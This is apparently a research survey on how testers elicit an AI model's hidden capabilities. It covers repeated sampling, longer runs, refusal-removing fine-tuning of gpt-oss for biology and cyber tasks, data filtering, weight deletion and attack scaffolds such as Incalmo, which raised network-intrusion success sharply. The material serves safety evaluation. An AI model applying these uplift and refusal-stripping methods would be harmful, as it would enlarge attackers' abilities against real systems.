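Because a model's answers vary from run to run, it may fail a single attempt at a task it can sometimes do. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

By the same reasoning, a short run of failures rules out little. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a team that has seen 50 straight failures has a 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the team would need 299 attempts without a success.

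By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures on Heelan's known flaw are consistent with a success rate of just under 3%. It may have been able to find the flaw about as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which found it three times.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, if a model lacks an idea that the task requires, it may lack it on every attempt. Wallace and colleagues allow for this when they estimate pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Written as a fraction, their formula is:

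pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α describes how closely the attempts resemble one another. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When α is smaller, k attempts are equivalent to only k^α independent ones. For example, if p is 2% and α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is about 18% instead of 87%.

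Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to retrieve hidden text. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They call this estimate naive, and it assumes that the curve holds well beyond small numbers of attempts. They also note that the threat model determines whether so many attempts are realistic. Someone searching open-source code on their own computer can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but an intruder on a live network probably can't.

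Sampling also requires a way to recognise the right answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers can check whether the model found the hidden text. Heelan had no such check and had to pick out the good reports himself, so part of the model's apparent success over many attempts may be due to the person or program sorting the results. A simple alternative is to ask the question several times and accept the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on biology questions and saw no improvement. It would probably not help in the 2% example either, because a correct answer that appears twice in a hundred attempts is unlikely to be the most common one.

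Models with very different abilities can get the same average score over many tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, when it had four attempts at each. A model that had a 25% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt would get about this score, as would a model that always solved the same 69% of the challenges and never solved the rest. More attempts would greatly raise the first model's score but not the second's. Success rates for individual tasks are therefore more useful than the overall score. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks from the security company Irregular, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

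### More computing time

Testers can also let the model work longer, by raising the limit on how much it writes before answering or by letting it continue for hours with tools. This rules out the possibility that the model failed only because the test ended too soon.

In the clearest example from OpenAI's account of Astra, the model had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, then exploit them. It ran at Ultra, the highest effort setting, in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding harness. It had web access, source code, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents, which are extra model runs that each take on part of the job. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them offer ideas or steer the research.

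Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. The kernel exploit took at most 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded a failure.

These results are strong evidence of what Astra can do in that set-up without expert guidance. They are weaker evidence about the network alone, because over 29 hours a model can run programs, read the results and divide up the work, and how much this helps depends on the scaffold. Extra time rules out a short time limit as the reason for a failure, but it also gives the surrounding software more opportunity to contribute.

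Irregular's results for the same model were more modest. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. The two sets of results are compatible, since the targets may have differed in difficulty and Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet. OpenAI acknowledges that further training, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more capability.

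Giving a model more computation does not always help much. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point in a capture-the-flag challenge and choose the best one, its results improved only slightly.

### Fine-tuning on the task

The most demanding method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a narrower set of examples. Wallace and colleagues used it in August 2025 to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss after OpenAI released it. They did this because, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), malicious parties could modify an open-weight model to make it more harmful, so testing only the released version would miss part of the risk.

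Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. They trained one version only to stop refusing, a second also to solve biology problems with a web browser, and a third also to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and a command line. They mainly compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology comparison and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, because it refused only 0.7% of the time there.

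The biology training raised scores substantially on several tests. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the rest, although the two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browser, so only the remainder could be new biological skill in the network.

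In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test tasks, so testers had no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning produced a gain on the professional challenges that was small enough to be chance, and no version of gpt-oss performed better than o3. The browser helped little. The fine-tuned model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful with it in only 4%.

Carro and colleagues argue that understanding when and why models fail is often more important than ranking them by a single score. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the failures here came from general weaknesses at long tasks and had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. A scaffold that kept track of time and progress might have prevented some of these failures. If so, the low scores understate what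 the same weights could do in another system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught one did not matter for the release decision, because an attacker would end up with the ability either way. The difference matters a great deal for claims about what the original model could do, because the fine-tuned model's score is evidence of what somebody could turn the original into.

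Sometimes it is fairly easy to tell whether training revealed an ability or added one. Dombrowski and colleagues' training, for example, changed compliance but not accuracy. The biology training for gpt-oss is harder to interpret, because Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. They also note that assembling some of the other data takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Any skill gained this way would come partly from o3 and from the people who prepared the data. In cybersecurity, they kept the professional challenges out of the training data, so a gain on those challenges could not come from memorising the answers, but the model could still have learned a general technique from the easier ones. A large gain after very little training, on problems unlike the training examples, would be better evidence that the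 ability was already there.

Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capability. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws from real software, and their scaffolds were simple. Restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have produced further gains. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

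A model's failure on a test also becomes less informative over time, because people find better ways to use the same weights. Anthropic's policy in August 2025 partly accounted for this. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company had to repeat its comprehensive safety evaluations once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model had not become notably more capable on automated tests.

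## Which stage of training does the capability come from?

Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama models without changing their accuracy on biology questions, so the models must have learned the biology earlier in training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, and often then reward its successful attempts at problems. The stage that produced an ability affects how a developer can remove it. If dangerous knowledge came from particular pretraining documents, the developer can leave them out, but only by training a new model from scratch. If a skill came from later training, the developer can change that training and keep the pretrained model. If the ability depends on a small, identifiable group of weights, deleting them might be enough.

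### Latent and absent abilities

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights.

In one experiment, researchers ran a few prompts through two versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one only pretrained and the other trained further. They used the differences in activations to estimate a direction associated with mathematical reasoning. They then translated this direction for a larger pretrained model, with 14 billion parameters, and added it to that model's activations while it worked. The larger model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the version that had gone through ordinary later training.

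One direction per layer can hold little mathematical knowledge, so most of what the larger model needed was probably already in its weights. Getting the direction still required training the smaller model. As with other kinds of elicitation, a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was missing. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret than steering because it can either bring out an ability or teach one.

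### Does reinforcement learning create new skills?

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on maths and code, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes them more reliable, a red team could find most of the eventual abilities by sampling the model many times before this training. But if it creates new skills, a reassuring test at that stage provides little evidence about the finished model.

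The usual evidence is a comparison of pass@k before and after training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites work by Yue and colleagues in which the trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the original models often caught up when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation. If the model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. Training can also concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, until some of the rare ones disappear.

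*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its experiment decisive evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Training a Qwen3 model raised its success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 attempts at each. The test had only 30 problems, which is too few to settle the question.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for a model trained to search for information. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. Greater reliability alone could explain this large improvement. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in sixteen. If training raises the rate to 40%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 64%. *KARL* also reports solutions to previously unsolved problems. This is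 better evidence of a new capability, but its strength depends on how many attempts the earlier model had.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines the two possibilities more exactly. Let S(M) be the set of problems that a model M would solve at least once given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of rounds of tool use. Training expands capability if S(trained) contains a problem that S(starting) does not. It improves efficiency on a problem in both sets if the trained model is more likely to solve it in a single attempt.

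Nobody can test this definition of expansion directly. A model that samples its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nearly every problem would belong to both sets. Zhai and colleagues therefore allow 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of search. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 200 search questions. For each type of question, they tested 100 problems:

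| Type of question | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, with no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning expands capability when one search depends on another, but the evidence for this is weak. The gains and losses are the same for independent searches, and the maths results suggest that a few problems can switch either way by luck. If each switch were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. Their comparison with imitation is stronger. Training the same model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions reduced its score on the dependent searches to 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the model trained on expert solutions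 missed, and missed only one that the other model solved.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They invented four algebraic systems, used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. They classed a problem as impossible if the model failed all 128 attempts, and as feasible if it succeeded on at least 12.5% of them. After training, 22.6% of the impossible problems became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60%.

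Their explanation is that small improvements multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step chain about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it completes the chain about 17% of the time. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result as support, because the training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet the model could then solve problems it had never been seen to solve.

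Whether a task looks impossible for a model also depends on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.24%, a model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. An attacker willing to make many attempts could therefore have the ability before the training that seems to create it. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues used, and the model that Zhai and colleagues used, had already been through some training after pretraining, so neither experiment isolates what pretraining contributed.

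Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them common. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, it may need examples of the combination first. If it lacks the component skills, it needs to learn those too.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Supervised training taught the models to do each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on mixed problems then improved only one of the models, a Gemma model, which went from zero to 48% on single attempts. According to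 its training records, this model improved because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, so there were some correct answers to reward.

A little instruction changed the outcome for the other two models. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, one of them, a Qwen3 model, succeeded on 6% of single attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The share of problems it solved within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so it did not just become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

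The apparent contradiction between Wang and colleagues' results and Qu's comes from what each study rewarded. Wang and colleagues rewarded single steps, where successes were frequent, and their models learned to build chains without ever training on them. Qu rewarded only complete solutions, which most of the models never produced.

Qu's results also suggest that testing component skills separately can be misleading. Some models had seen the second operation only in worked examples of mixed problems. They scored almost zero on that operation alone, yet after reinforcement learning they solved between 17% and 40% of the mixed problems on single attempts. If the same happens with cyberattacks, a model could fail a test of one stage but still carry out that stage during a full attack, or pass a test of every stage but fail to complete an attack.

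Qu leaves programming for future work. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions one study, ProRL, that reported lasting expansion on some difficult coding tasks and plateaus on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the starting model already suits the task, which is close to Qu's view.

### Leaving out the data

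Data filtering allows a more direct test of where knowledge comes from. A developer trains two models in the same way but removes the hazardous material from one model's training data. If only the model trained on that material can answer questions about it, the knowledge probably came from those documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the whole collection. For another, they filtered out every document that contained enough terms from a list of keywords about dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They then tested both models on harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of biological threats.

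Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no overall loss of unrelated knowledge. This is good evidence that the knowledge came from the removed documents, but it doesn't show which ones, because the researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

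The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Models whose knowledge was suppressed after pretraining resisted for less than a tenth as long. One suppression method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics, and even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' terms, the knowledge was close to absent from the filtered models but still latent in the suppressed ones.

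O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much for a capable attacker. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, and note that the makers of the dataset they used reported spending over $200,000 on it and its tests.

Filtering kept the models from learning some facts, but they could still read and apply facts that somebody else supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A search tool could therefore restore much of what the filter removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model. Circuit breaking blocked the use of supplied facts, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

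It is unclear how far the result extends beyond factual knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, their models sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such knowledge. They tested their models only with multiple-choice questions about biology.

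The ability to find software flaws is probably harder to remove by filtering training data, because a model might learn it from ordinary code and general reasoning as well as from articles on security. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvement, and if that is right, there may be no separate set of documents to filter out.

### Finding the weights responsible

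Filtering has to happen before training. Finding and changing the relevant weights in a finished model would be much more convenient, but an early study gave reason to doubt that approach. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a method called causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. In one example, the model had to name the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" inside the model cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. The layers that recover the most probability appear to store the fact.

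Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between where tracing locates a fact in a model and where edits to that fact work best. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 nearly always worked, even though tracing placed many facts in other layers. So if changing some weights removes a behaviour, a red team can't conclude that the underlying knowledge was stored in those weights. The knowledge may remain in other parts of the network. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a testbed for measuring how precisely knowledge-removal methods locate the knowledge they target.

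A developer can avoid the search by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology in a small model trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model learned from some of the other articles with those weights switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

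They then measured how many steps of fine-tuning the model needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model again. It needed 350, the same as a model trained without biology or related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. A model that had gone through RMU, a method of removing knowledge after training, needed only 50.

The method also tolerates labelling mistakes, which are a serious problem for filtering. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. Once the labelled text has trained certain weights to handle Spanish, the unlabelled text mostly changes those same weights.

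This is consistent with the work of Hase and colleagues, who looked for facts in a model whose ordinary training did not control where they were stored. The method gives testers a useful comparison, because a single training run produces two versions of a model, one with the knowledge and one without it. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models had just 64 million and 254 million parameters, too few for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. They also expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information.

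Of these filtering and deletion experiments, removing Spanish comes closest to removing a general skill, and it is a fairly easy case because Spanish has many words that English lacks. None of the experiments tried to remove programming ability. Finding a flaw requires much of the same code and reasoning as fixing one, so a developer might not be able to delete the first ability without damaging the second.

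## How much do scaffolds and tools add?

An attacker uses more than a model's weights. A red team can measure what the scaffold contributes by changing it while keeping the weights fixed. A single comparison of this kind can mislead because, as Heelan's results suggested, the same help may make a large difference to one model and none to another.

### Crossing two models with two scaffolds

The basic experiment takes two models and two scaffolds and tests all four combinations on the same tasks. Here is an invented example, in which the task is to break into a test server and "alone" means that the model has a plain command line and nothing else:

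| | Alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2% | 12% |
| Stronger model | 10% | 60% |

The scaffold raises the weaker model's success rate by 10 percentage points, from 2% to 12%, and the stronger model's by 50, from 10% to 60%. The difference between these gains is called the interaction, which here is 60 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 40 points. If the two improvements only added up, the stronger model (worth 8 points) and the scaffold (worth 10) would together raise the success rate from 2% to 20%. The other 40 points appear only when the stronger model uses the scaffold.

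Some people still want a single figure for each part. Shapley shares, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, provide one by averaging what each part adds over the possible orders of adding them. The stronger model adds 8 points if it comes first and 48 if it comes after the scaffold, so its share is 28. The scaffold adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The two shares add up to the total gain of 58 points.

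With two parts, this gives each part its separate gain plus half the interaction (8 + 20 and 10 + 20). The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the data supports it over any other split. The shares also don't predict the effect of removing one part. Going back to the weaker model would lower the score by 48 points, and removing the scaffold would lower it by 50.

When there is a large interaction between model and scaffold, it is misleading to say that either one "has" the capability. Suppose the threat model requires an attack to work at least half the time. The stronger model passes this test only with the scaffold, and the weaker model fails even with it. The testers can't tell from the four success rates whether the scaffold revealed an ability or added one, so they would have to look at what the scaffold does.

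The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. In this example, the scaffold multiplies both models' success rates by six, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. Percentage points make more sense for counting successful attacks per hundred attempts. The Shapley shares also depend on the comparison model. If the weaker model scored 0% both with and without the scaffold, the shares would be 35 points for the stronger model and 25 for the scaffold, even though neither the stronger model nor the scaffold had changed. Publishing all four results is therefore safer than publishing a share.

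With more models and scaffolds, researchers can split the variation in scores statistically. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, divides it into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. It defines the "harness share" as the fraction of the variation due to the harness or the interaction. In the invented example, the sums of squares are 784 for the model, 900 for the scaffold and 400 for the interaction, out of 2,084, so the harness share is 62%. A model share calculated the same way would be 57%, rather than the remaining 38%, because both shares include the whole interaction.

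Changing one setting at a time requires less testing. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia used this approach to measure how individual variables affected two models' success in capture-the-flag tests. It is a good way to find out which settings matter, but it can miss the effects of combining them. A tester who started with the weaker model alone and changed one thing at a time would see 10% and 12%, and would have no reason to expect 60%.

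### The same model with a better memory

One of the clearest real comparisons involves a harmless skill. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off.

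The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but Astra earned them at different levels of reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

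The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level, so a bigger budget does not explain the gap. At maximum effort, they cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

Reasoning effort and memory seem to be partial substitutes. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other harness, an interaction of about −26 points. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since a score of 96.7% leaves almost no room for improvement.

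The Provider Adapter, as described here, includes no knowledge of the games. It lets Astra keep what it has already worked out, which is good reason to think that most of the ability was in the network and that the Standard harness limited its performance. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it allows comparisons between companies and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the higher score is a better guide to what people could do with Astra.

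Two months earlier, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about its own results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, although Astra's later scores point the same way.

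According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The disagreement is about whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the harness suited OpenAI's models less well than Anthropic's, even though it was nominally the same for both.

News coverage then mixed up the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so the newer model adds about 55 points. Fully separating the effects of model and harness would also require Sol's Provider Adapter score on the same games. OpenAI's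 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a semi-private set.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human players had no such help. However, Astra wrote the solvers itself, using a code runner that people supplied. A tool that a model writes during a test is much better evidence about the model than one somebody else wrote for it.

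### A layer that carries out the attack

In cybersecurity, people often write the most important tools in advance. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which an intruder gets into one machine and uses it to reach others. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least one critical asset, such as sensitive data. The attacks relied on publicly known flaws.

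They first gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, a command line and a prompt they had written with a security expert. This setup, the best of the existing approaches they tried, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. They then put their own software, Incalmo, between the model and the network, and the same model succeeded in 37. Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost at most $15.

With Incalmo, the model mostly plans. It chooses a broad task, such as infecting a particular machine, and specialised programs called task agents carry it out using methods security professionals consider good practice. Other parts of the software track the information the system has gathered and the machines it controls.

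Incalmo's task agents supplied a large part of the competence that the models lacked. With only the command line and the expert prompt, the models carried out between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks correctly, wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, and lost track of what they had done. These failures suggest that Incalmo does much more than translate, although Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says that it "works like a translator" between the AI's thoughts and the specific commands.

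Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model, also succeeded in most of the 40 networks when it had Incalmo. That is at least 21 networks, so replacing Haiku 3.5 with Sonnet 4 gained at most 16 when both had Incalmo, while adding Incalmo to Sonnet 4 gained 34. Singer and colleagues conclude that the software matters more than the size of the model.

The software may still need a model. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an attack program with over 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, and it was largely unable to complete the ten networks in that comparison. Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so this is only a rough check. A better check would run Incalmo's task agents with a planner that picks tasks at random. If random choices worked nearly as well as Sonnet 4's, the model would be contributing very little.

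The gain from Incalmo may also shrink as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a simple harness for testing networks, describes how researchers gradually replaced complicated early harnesses with simpler ones and more capable models. A newer model might do much of the task agents' work with a plain command line. Its score without Incalmo would then be closer to its score with it, because the model itself would have the capability that the software used to supply. To find out, a red team would have to test each new model both with and without Incalmo.

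### Supplying a correct intermediate result

Crossing shows how much a scaffold adds, but not which step of the task it helps with. To find out, testers can do one step for the system and see whether it finishes the rest. For example, if a system can't produce a working exploit, they can tell it where the flaw is. If it then succeeds, finding the flaw was probably the obstacle.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, worked out this method for models that process images and video as well as text. They divide a task into steps, record which steps depend on which, and measure how often a model gets a step right in three situations:

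- **Natural capability:** the model receives no help with the earlier steps.
- **Intrinsic capability:** the testers supply correct answers to the earlier steps.
- **Resilience capability:** the testers supply wrong answers to the earlier steps.

Each measure is P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability that the model gets the step right (X = 1) when the testers themselves set the state of the earlier steps (A) to a. Most failures come from earlier mistakes when intrinsic capability is much higher than natural capability, but if intrinsic capability is also low, the model is bad at the step itself.

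Hu and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks that people had broken down in this way. On reasoning steps, which they call cognitive, the models averaged 0.41 unassisted (natural capability) and 0.72 when given correct answers to the earlier steps (intrinsic capability), which removed 54% of the errors. Reasoning looked like the models' weakest area in the unassisted scores, but with correct earlier answers it was second only to perception. Steps involving space or time improved much less, with about three-quarters of the errors remaining.

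Wrong answers also raised scores on the reasoning steps above the unassisted level in 10 of the 12 models, perhaps because even a wrong answer shows the model how to break down the problem. A red team should therefore include a run with a false intermediate result. If a false location for the flaw helps almost as much as the true one, the system probably needed a plan more than it needed the location.

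Giving models the answer to the one step where it helped most produced 84% of the gain from giving them every answer, and that was seldom the step on which they scored lowest. In one task, supplying the correct answer to one step raised the final success rate from 0.27 to 0.65, although the models scored lower on another step. A tester who scores each stage of an attack separately and looks for the lowest score could easily pick the wrong bottleneck.

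Incalmo is a little like this kind of intervention, because its task agents carry out the model's chosen tasks much more reliably than the model could. The jump from 3 networks to 37 is what one would expect if Sonnet 4 could plan an attack but couldn't carry it out. But Incalmo also gave the model a short menu of tasks and a record of its progress, which must have made planning easier. To separate these effects, testers could keep the menu and make the task agents fail as often as the model did on the command line. A collapse in the success rate would show that execution was the main obstacle.

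The method is harder to use on attacks than on puzzles. The location of a flaw may reveal how to exploit it, so supplying the result of one step can complete part of the next. A target may also have several routes to it, and a system that fails a step on one route can sometimes take another.

### Making the comparison fair

The most obvious way to spoil a comparison of scaffolds is to let some use more computing than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra computing improved the capture-the-flag results of some models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. A scaffold that calls the model more often may therefore look better only because it uses more computing. *PLE* (2026), an engineering benchmark, addresses this by giving every scaffold the same reasoning effort and six hours. But it tested GPT-6 Astra only in Codex and Grok 4.7 only in its maker's own scaffold, so those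 two models' scores can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

The budget question also applies to *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026). The paper ran one model in four different scaffolds on 33 capture-the-flag challenges. The best scaffold solved 15, and the four solved 17 between them when run separately. A system in which scaffolds exchanged their findings solved 19, including at least two that no scaffold had solved separately. Combining the scaffolds may have helped, but the combined system probably also used more computing than a single scaffold, and the best scaffold might have solved a few more challenges with the same total budget.

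Another problem is that developers may tune a scaffold to one model. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 analysed biological data with 38.4% accuracy in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. The researchers tested Latch only with Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether other models would also gain 23 points over the basic harness.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) has an example of how different the answer can be from model to model. It compares harnesses that AI agents built, each running three other models on five tasks. A harness built by GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.309 and one built by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.285, so they look about equally good. The results for two of the three models look completely different:

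| Model inside the harness | GPT-6.1 Sol's harness | DeepSeek's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.435 | 0.094 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.072 | 0.366 |

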